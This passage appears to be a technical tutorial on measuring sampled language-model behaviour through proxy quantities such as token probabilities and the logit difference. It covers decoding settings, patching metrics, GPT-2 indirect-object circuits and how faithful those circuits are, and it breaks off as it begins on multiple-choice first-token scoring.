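# Measuring discrete sampled behaviour in language models through proxy quantities

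## How text is sampled and why its properties are hard to measure

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Most of what people want to know about a model concerns the text it produces, such as whether it refuses a request, how many items a list has, or whether a line of reasoning backtracks. None of these properties exists until all the tokens have been picked, and a second run on the same prompt may turn out differently.

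Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's output by its internal computations. Because the properties of sampled text are hard to measure, researchers in this field often use a proxy, which is a number they can get from a single pass through the network, such as how much higher one token scores than another. Whether a finding about the proxy also holds for the text depends on what happens between the prompt and the finished response, and has to be tested empirically.

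### From prompt to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long row of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer computes two updates, one by attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one by a feed-forward network. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the process as plain addition:

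$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention update and $m_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward update. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a list of raw scores called logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because the layers add their updates (apart from a normalisation step), researchers can split a logit into the contributions of individual components.

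The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With a temperature $T$, which the user sets, the probability of token $k$ with logit $z_k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit's value is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. The simplest stochastic version draws each token at random with its softmax probability. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, and raising it spreads the draw more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same text every time. That text need not be the most probable one overall, because a less likely token now can lead to a more likely sequence (Baptista, Stuart and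 Tran, *Large Language Models*, 2026).

Top-k and top-p sampling are two common ways to exclude improbable tokens, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the steps for both. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, so the number kept varies from step to step. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one and draw a token from them. A made-up vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, illustrates how much these settings matter.

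| Decoding setting | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same network. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would give the same result here as top-k with $k = 2$, since A and B together have a probability of 91%.

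Generation stops when the model samples the end-of-sequence token (EOS) or when the text reaches a length limit. EOS is a special vocabulary entry that can be sampled at any step, so the length of a response depends on sampling, just as its wording does.

### Sampled behaviour and its expected value

Let $y$ stand for a finished text. A sampled behaviour is a function $f(y)$ that anyone holding the text can evaluate. It may take the values 0 and 1, as with "the response contains a refusal", or it may be a count, such as the number of items in a list. For a prompt $x$, the quantity of interest is usually its expected value,

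$$\mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \sum_{y} f(y)\,\prod_{i} \tilde p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $\tilde p$ is the next-token probability after temperature and truncation, and $y_{<i}$ is the text generated so far. For a yes-or-no behaviour the expected value is the rate at which it occurs. The rate belongs to a model, a prompt and a set of decoding settings taken together. "This model refuses 30% of the time" is an incomplete statement until someone adds the other two.

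Nobody can compute the sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens. It has to be estimated by generating texts, evaluating $f$ on each and taking the average. Developers face the same problem when they train models by reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores whole responses. Baptista and colleagues note that developers also approximate the expected reward by sampling.

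A proxy is a quantity researchers measure in place of $f(y)$ because it takes less compute, is continuous or is differentiable. Examples include the logit difference between two candidate tokens and the probability of a particular first token.

### Tools for looking inside

Most proxies are used with a tool for inspecting or changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the logits. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a ranking of possible next tokens based on the computation up to that layer. A linear probe is a linear function trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of the input, from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it does not show that the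 model uses the information for its predictions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and ideally a person can say what it responds to. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that the error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, classes SAEs as "proxy models" and warns that they may contain features and circuits that the original network lacks. "Proxy" here means a substitute for the network under study, whereas a proxy quantity is a substitute for a property of the text. A study that uses an SAE to explain a logit difference relies on both substitutions and needs separate evidence for each.

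Other tools change the activations. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, to see what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value recorded on a different input. In their example, a researcher saves a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation substituted, and looks at how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream during generation to change the text, for instance from positive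 to negative sentiment.

Patching a large network piece by piece takes at least one run per piece. Attribution replaces those runs with an estimate from gradients, which are the rates at which a chosen output number changes when each activation changes slightly. Ferrando and colleagues report that one version, edge attribution patching, scores every connection between components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

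Researchers have fewer tools for measuring finished text. When a simple rule cannot recognise a behaviour, they often give the text to a judge model, a second language model that labels or scores it. To learn how often a behaviour occurs, they resample by generating many continuations from the same point and counting those that show it.

### What stands in the way of measuring the text

Counting is noisy. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 30% of responses and a researcher draws 100 of them. For a yes-or-no score with observed mean $\bar s$ over $n$ independent samples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

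$$\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$$

which here comes to 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 21% to 39%. Halving the error takes 400 samples, and bringing it down to one point takes 2,100. A comparison before and after an intervention contains this error on both sides.

Spreading the samples over many prompts adds another source of variance, because prompts differ in how often they elicit the behaviour. Miller separates the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of prompts and another from the randomness of each answer. Drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the second part. In his worked example, with yes-or-no scores and prompt difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawing two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, drawing four reduces it by half, and drawing more can never reduce it by more than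 two thirds.

Treating related data points as independent makes the error look smaller than it is. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has many questions about each passage. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP when he accounted for this grouping, and 0.44 when he did not. Sampling many continuations from a few prompts creates the same kind of grouping. Published comparisons often ignore this kind of noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

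Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, and often removes what is being studied too. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed across questions from 1/3 to 1, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, every probability above 1/2 becomes 1 and every probability below 1/2 becomes 0, which raises the average score to 3/4 although the network has not changed.

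Greedy decoding is still useful in mechanistic experiments. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) uses it to test how changes to the logits rescue a failed solution, so that the new text follows deterministically from the intervention, and switches to a temperature of 0.6 to simulate realistic use. Using both seems sensible, provided that nobody interprets the greedy result as a rate under sampling.

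Attribution would be difficult even with unlimited samples, because it needs an output that varies smoothly with the activations. Under greedy decoding, a small change to the logits almost always leaves the top-ranked token the same, so the gradient is almost always zero. Where the top two tokens swap ranks, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Random sampling has the same problem, because for a fixed random number the drawn token stays the same until it suddenly changes.

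The expected value $\mathbb{E}[f(y)]$ varies smoothly, and reinforcement learning exploits this, but it has to generate fresh samples at every training step. Testing each part of a network separately also requires many samples. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so generating 100 responses for each ablated head would take over 100,000 responses for a single prompt. A logit or a probability has a usable gradient after only one pass, which is why Ferrando and colleagues can list them as the common targets for attribution.

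Yes-or-no measures also miss partial effects. Suppose token A leads token B by 3 logits, and ablating a component cuts the lead to 1. Greedy decoding still outputs A, so a count of changed answers shows no effect, even though the lead has shrunk by two thirds. At temperature 1, A's share of the two tokens' combined probability falls from 95% to 73%, but sampling would reveal this only with enough samples. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that a continuous measure, the fraction of a logit difference that a patch removes, reflects the patch's success better than the fraction of predictions it flips.

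Heimersheim and Nanda describe a form of built-in redundancy called backup heads, which are attention heads that become active when researchers disable another head. They cite a finding that backup heads make up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. The remaining 0.3 shows in the logits but may well not change any answers.

Continuous measures can disagree with each other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and found that the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by the answer's probability than by the logit difference. A researcher who replaces a threshold with a continuous measure still has to justify the choice of measure.

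Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one different draw can change the rest of the response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes the Forking Tokens Hypothesis, which holds that replacing some individual tokens with others the model could plausibly have drawn significantly changes the outcome of the text that follows. The paper predicts that most tokens affect only the surface of the text.

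Model outputs can diverge at an inconspicuous token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares greedy solutions to three school mathematics problems by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, before and after weakening one internal direction that favours frequent tokens. The solutions in each pair are identical until they diverge at a single token. In one pair, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and reached the right answer. The paper presents these pairs as illustrations and makes no causal claim about the diverging token.

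A proxy read at one fixed position misses all such consequences, and so does a series of readings under teacher forcing, in which researchers supply the correct preceding text at each step regardless of what the model would have produced. For example, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) feeds in the reference letters when scoring a model's completion of a three-letter acronym, so a wrong first letter cannot lead to a wrong second letter, although it can in sampled text. Small differences per token also add up over a long response. A 200-token text that stays on course with probability 0.999 at each step reaches the end without a departure 82% of the time, compared with 13% for a probability of 0.99.

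### When one token settles the matter

For some behaviours none of this arises. Take a multiple-choice question with a prompt that makes the model give its answer letter as the very first token, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if that letter is A. Of all the texts in the sum for $\mathbb{E}[f(y)]$, only those that begin with A count, and the probabilities of everything that might follow the A add up to one. What is left is

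$$\mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \tilde p(\text{A} \mid x)$$

The probability of the token equals the frequency that repeated sampling would converge on, so it is not a proxy, and one forward pass can replace an unlimited number of samples. Miller recommends using this probability in evaluations that permit it. In his example with evenly spread question difficulties, this reduces variance by two-thirds, the limit that resampling approaches as the number of samples grows.

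The equality holds for the probability under the decoding settings in use. Token C in the table above has a raw probability of 9%, but it never appears under top-k sampling with $k = 2$, and it appears in almost 19% of draws at temperature 2. If several tokens count as the same answer, such as a letter with and without a leading space, their probabilities must be added. The token must also determine whether the event occurs. If the response may open with "The answer is" or with reasoning, the probability that the first token is a given letter covers only one of the ways the model can give that answer.

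The same reasoning applies partway through a response, given the text so far. If a single token marks the end of a list, the model's probabilities can give the exact chance that a particular half-written list stops there. This calculation doesn't give the number of items in a complete list, because the chance of stopping at each point depends on which items were sampled earlier.

The probability of one exact string, even a long one, can be computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. But a behaviour such as refusing, or changing course in an argument, covers an immense number of different strings. Listing them all quickly becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token openings. To measure such behaviours, researchers have to sample repeatedly or accept a proxy.

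## Choosing between two names: the logit difference

GPT-2 small is a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and one of its most closely studied abilities is finishing a sentence with the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random places, objects and names that are a single token for GPT-2.

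The whole behaviour fits into one token, so the probability of "Mary" already equals the rate at which sampling would produce it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless did most of their work with another number, the logit difference:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{IO}} - z_{\text{S}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{IO}}}{p_{\text{S}}}$$

The two forms are equal at temperature 1 because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio. Across 100,000 prompts, $\Delta$ averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was 49%.

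These figures are compatible. A draw at temperature 1 produces the indirect object about half the time, and most of the remaining probability belongs to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because the right name must outrank every other word in the vocabulary, not just the other name. The logit difference measures something narrower than either, namely which name GPT-2 small would be more likely to produce if the next word had to be one of the two.

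### Following the names through the network

An attention head moves information from one token's position to another, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. To find the ones that matter for this choice, Wang and colleagues devised path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching prompt containing three unrelated names. If the average logit difference dropped sharply, the head had been supplying information about the right name.

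Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 produced large drops in the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to the indirect object and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name mover heads. The logit difference rose when patching removed the information from two other heads. These negative name mover heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

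The researchers then worked backwards. By path patching into the name movers, they found four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject. Further back, they found heads that detect that the subject's name occurs twice. The circuit, the part of the network that carries out the task, has 26 heads and amounts to a short algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

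Some of the evidence for this account doesn't depend on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues passed names through the name movers' weights and found the same name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict that if the model detects the repeated name, repeating the right one should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher than the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about the subject instead, the wrong name scored higher in only 0.4%.

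### Why subtract one logit from another

The residual stream is a sum, so the logit difference is almost a sum too. Let $o_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position, and let $w_k$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $k$. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c o_c\cdot(w_{\text{IO}} - w_{\text{S}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale in the final normalisation step, with the fixed parts of that step absorbed into the $w$ vectors. Each term is one component's direct contribution, in logits. The relation is only nearly linear because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* notes that such scales vary little between examples in trained models.

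Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer. In their example, a component always lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, but the component's effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on all of them.

Subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes a head that boosts every name in the vocabulary. Such a head makes "Mary" more likely but doesn't favour it over "John", so it adds nothing to $\Delta$. Wang and colleagues' control prompts seem to show a similar effect. The additional sentence about the subject raised the indirect object's average probability from 49% to 59%, but raised the logit difference only from 3.55 to 3.64. Most of the added probability presumably came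 from words other than the two names, so the sentence mainly made GPT-2 small more likely to produce a name.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) counts 32,477 connections between components in GPT-2 small. Attribution avoids a separate patching run for each by using a first-order estimate. Let $m(a)$ be the value of the chosen metric on the clean prompt when one activation has the value $a$. Let $a_{\text{clean}}$ be its normal value and $a_{\text{corr}}$ its value on the altered prompt. A Taylor expansion gives

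$$m(a_{\text{corr}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_a m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

Patching measures the left side, and the right side is the change in the activation times the metric's gradient. For a connection between two components, the formula uses the change in the first component's output and the gradient at the second component's input.

The formula needs a metric that is a single number with a usable gradient, which rules out "the word the model picked". The gradient at the clean activation must also approximate the metric's slope over the whole distance between the two values. Probability often fails this second requirement. A token's log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by exactly 2 when its logit rises by 2 and all the others stay the same. If the log-odds start at −6, this raises the probability from 0.25% to 1.80%, a gain of about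 1.6 percentage points. If they start at −1, the probability rises from 26.9% to 73.1%, a gain of 46 points. The first-order formula, whose gradient here is $p(1-p)$, predicts gains of 0.5 and 39 points, so it underestimates the small gain by two thirds and the large one by about a sixth. With log-odds as the metric, the formula correctly predicts a gain of 2 in both cases.

The logit difference is close to linear only in the final residual stream. Earlier activations pass through attention and feed-forward layers, so attribution can be inaccurate even with a good metric. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many points between the two values. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses 200 steps in its GPT-2 experiments.

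Even then, good scores for single connections do not guarantee a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients with ACDC, an automated method that patches connections and removes them one at a time, on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open models. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy, while circuits of the same size found with integrated gradients kept 2–15%. The paper points out that ranking connections independently can leave a set that does not join up.

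### Five measures of the same change

A made-up example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose that "Mary" has a logit of 3.5 and "John" has a logit of 0. The rest of the vocabulary together has the same probability as "Mary", spread so thinly that no other single token ranks above "Mary". These values roughly resemble those of GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt. The table gives five metrics for three possible effects of an intervention.

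| Metric | Before | Both names +1 | Mary +1 | John −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Log probability of Mary | −0.71 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| Probability of Mary | 49.3% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 49.7% |
| Rank of Mary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence from "Before" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

The KL divergence compares the complete next-token distributions before and after the intervention:

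$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{before}}\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}) = \sum_k P_{\text{before}}(k)\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(k)}{P_{\text{after}}(k)}$$

In the table, only the logit difference distinguishes a boost to Mary from a boost to names in general. But it doesn't show whether Mary gained or John lost, which is obvious from the probability of Mary.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider log probability a good metric overall, but it saturates. Once a token is the clear favourite, its log probability can barely rise. Raising the log-odds from 4 to 6 moves it only from −0.018 to −0.002, while the logit difference rises by the full 2. Log probability also doesn't show whether the right answer rose or its rivals fell. Probability has the same weaknesses and also exaggerates effects near the middle of its range, as the worked example above showed.

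Accuracy and rank miss partial effects. When several components push in the same direction, these metrics may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the output past a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with the forward pass, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

KL divergence suits a different question, whether an intervention changed the output at all. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task and is awkward to compute. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values on one Pythia model because rounding turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros. Otherwise, its experiments with KL led to qualitatively the same conclusions as those with logit and probability differences.

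*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* measured the rounding problem on IOI. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the connection scores for GPT-2 small were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%, but the ranking of connections barely changed. In 16-bit floating point, 81.4% of the scores were wrong and their rank correlation with the correct values fell to 0.74, although 96% of the top 1,000 connections were still the right ones. Rounding errors would therefore have little effect on a study that looks only at the strongest connections, but could substantially affect one that cuts connections at a very low KL threshold.

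### Where GPT-2 XL looks up a fact

The factual-recall experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* shows how much the choice of metric can change a conclusion. Earlier work had proposed that a model retrieves a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, in feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested this in 2023 on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted each prompt so that the model no longer gave the answer, then restored the clean feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at one token position and measured how much of the answer this recovered.

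They used two kinds of corruption. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors the model starts with. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Symmetric token replacement swaps the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum, so that the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own correct answer.

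For each combination of corruption and metric, the researchers summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In the same network, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability with token replacement. Measured by logit difference, it looks about a fifth more important, and with noise it looks less important than they do. The columns probably differ because probability increases more when a patch brings the answer near the steep part of the probability curve, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

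Zhang and Nanda also distrust the noise because it seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names swapped, but noise splits the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Because noise leaves the prompt without a definite wrong answer, the researchers had to take one from the replacement prompt to compute a logit difference.

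These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, all now old. The arithmetic behind the disagreement applies to any model with a softmax output, but finding out how far the ratios diverge in a current model requires measuring them in that model.

### How the difference can mislead

Researchers often report patching results as a fraction of the logit difference recovered:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

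An $R$ of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an $R$ of 1 means it restored the clean value. Suppose $\Delta$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on a corrupted prompt where John is the right answer. If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both names the same logit, $\Delta$ becomes 0 and $R$ is 0.5, although the patch has restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda are particularly concerned about this false positive because a corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, and any general damage will lower that probability. Checking each answer's logit or log probability separately exposes the problem.

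Components that work against the right answer also distort recovery scores. If a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 2.5, the total is 3.5. A proposed circuit with only 60% of the helpful contribution and none of the negative heads gives 3.6, which counts as 103% recovery. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when a simpler version of their circuit, without the negative name movers or any backup heads, matched the full model's logit difference about as well as the 26-head version did.

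Backup heads can hide a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a component does little in normal operation.

Recovery scores can also go far above 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first parse, and found a circuit with a score of 3.48 for one type and 0.20 for another. A score of 3.48 is a poor result because the circuit favours one continuation far more strongly than the full model does. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that uses the logit difference by default in its own studies, keeps negative ratios instead of rounding them up to zero, because the sign carries information.

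*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, separates two aims that a single recovery score combines. One of its scores rewards circuits for performing the task well. The other measures how far a circuit's recovery is from exactly 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so overshooting counts against a circuit as much as falling short. KL divergence also penalises deviations in both directions, but it includes changes unrelated to the task.

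Plain probability is worse than the logit difference at finding negative components, because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that one corruption of the IOI prompts reduced the right name's average probability to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, which missed their detection threshold of 2.7. With a stronger corruption, the probability started at 0.05%, and neither head could be found using this metric, though both could still be found using the logit difference.

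### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching, and the best metric depends on the use. Exploratory patching changes one component at a time across the network to form a hypothesis about which ones matter. It needs a continuous and roughly linear metric because most components contribute only a little. Confirmatory patching tests a finished hypothesis, typically by replacing everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checking whether the behaviour remains. They think accuracy can be a good metric here, since the circuit is supposed to explain how the model gets the answer right, and they expect all reasonable metrics to agree.

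An experiment in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows why exploration needs a follow-up. Makelov, Lange and Nanda searched one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small for a single direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only 4.2% of the predictions. The direction looked like a major part of the mechanism when measured by logit difference, but a researcher looking at accuracy might have dismissed it.

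It was neither. Patching the entire layer had an effect of −8%, slightly in the wrong direction. The discovered direction had two parts. One varies with the name order but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but normally stays nearly constant. Patching along both activated a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. The logit difference measured the patch's effect correctly, but it would have been a mistake to infer from that effect how the model normally works.

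Confirming a circuit has proved less clear-cut than Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this figure with other defensible procedures. It rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. When they ablated connections at specific token positions, which is the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well above 100%. The score fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position.

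Even the order of averaging mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, and got much higher values. To see why, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.4. The ratio of the averages is 83%, but the individual ratios are 75% and 400%, which average to 238%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for ordinary prompts also varied widely, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many individual sentences.

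Wang and colleagues had already run a harsher test, looking for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Random sets produced little discrepancy, but a search for the worst cases found one of 3.09 logits, 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads account for much of the behaviour on typical prompts, but the circuit is incomplete.

### Other prompts, other circuits

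The logit difference doesn't measure whether the model will produce a name at all, and some ablation methods leave this out too. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing activations with their average over prompts that all call for a name preserves the information that a name should come next. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the resulting circuit must also contain whatever makes the model output a name. They conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only when combined with an ablation method and a metric. *MIB* likewise states in a footnote that "the metric defines the task".

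The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the subject, they found one of the three name movers using the logit difference. When they altered the first mention and the indirect object instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether one task has one circuit. They mixed two tasks into a single dataset and used a standard method to find one circuit for both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition recovered 92% of the logit difference on addition and −17% on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit for the box task recovered 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. A circuit found from the mixed data recovered 92% on addition and 70% on boxes. Those two scores don't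 reveal that this circuit combines different mechanisms, but its connections do, since 15% of them were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of versions. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI, they transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs. A high recovery score on Wang and colleagues' templates is therefore evidence about those templates, and further tests are needed to show whether the result holds for indirect objects in general.

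Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies and KL divergence as the metric. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on one another's words. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections common to most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The contrast with Rai and colleagues' IOI results may come from the task, since all 9 pairs in their own sequence-copying test also transferred both ways. Copying may be more uniform inside these models than IOI is. Both studies needed the transfer test because differences in connections alone would not have shown whether the mechanisms differed.

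Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the circuit-finding method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this can make a circuit look far better than it is, raising measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Names in IOI are single tokens by design, but researchers now also apply the logit difference to longer answers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares logit differences on clean and corrupted prompts, and uses only the first token of answers that span several tokens, such as some country names. This leaves out the rest of the answer. If "United" is one token, the logit difference between "United Kingdom" and "United States" is zero, however strongly the model favours one of them.

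## Multiple-choice answers: the first token and the written answer

The choice between "Mary" and "John" fits into one token, and a multiple-choice question seems to offer the same convenience for a test of real knowledge. The prompt gives a question and several lettered options, and the evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters as the first token of the response. The most probable letter counts as the answer:

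$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a\in\{\text{A, B, C, D}\}} p(a\mid x)$$

First-token scoring doesn't require interpreting any text, but the score matches the model's behaviour only if the response begins with its answer letter.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that there was often no better method for earlier models. Classifiers such as BERT had an output layer that could assign probabilities only to the available options. Models such as T5 had trained on many tasks with fixed answer formats and were good at producing an option label. The original GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, so the text it produced after a question was hard to interpret as an answer, but ranking the letters still gave a result. Developers then began training models to hold conversations, and these chat models may open a reply with "Sure!" or decline to answer, even when the prompt asks for a single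 letter.

### Llama 2 and Mistral compared with their own text

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the model's written answer. They tested six open chat models from 2023: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders and used greedy decoding.

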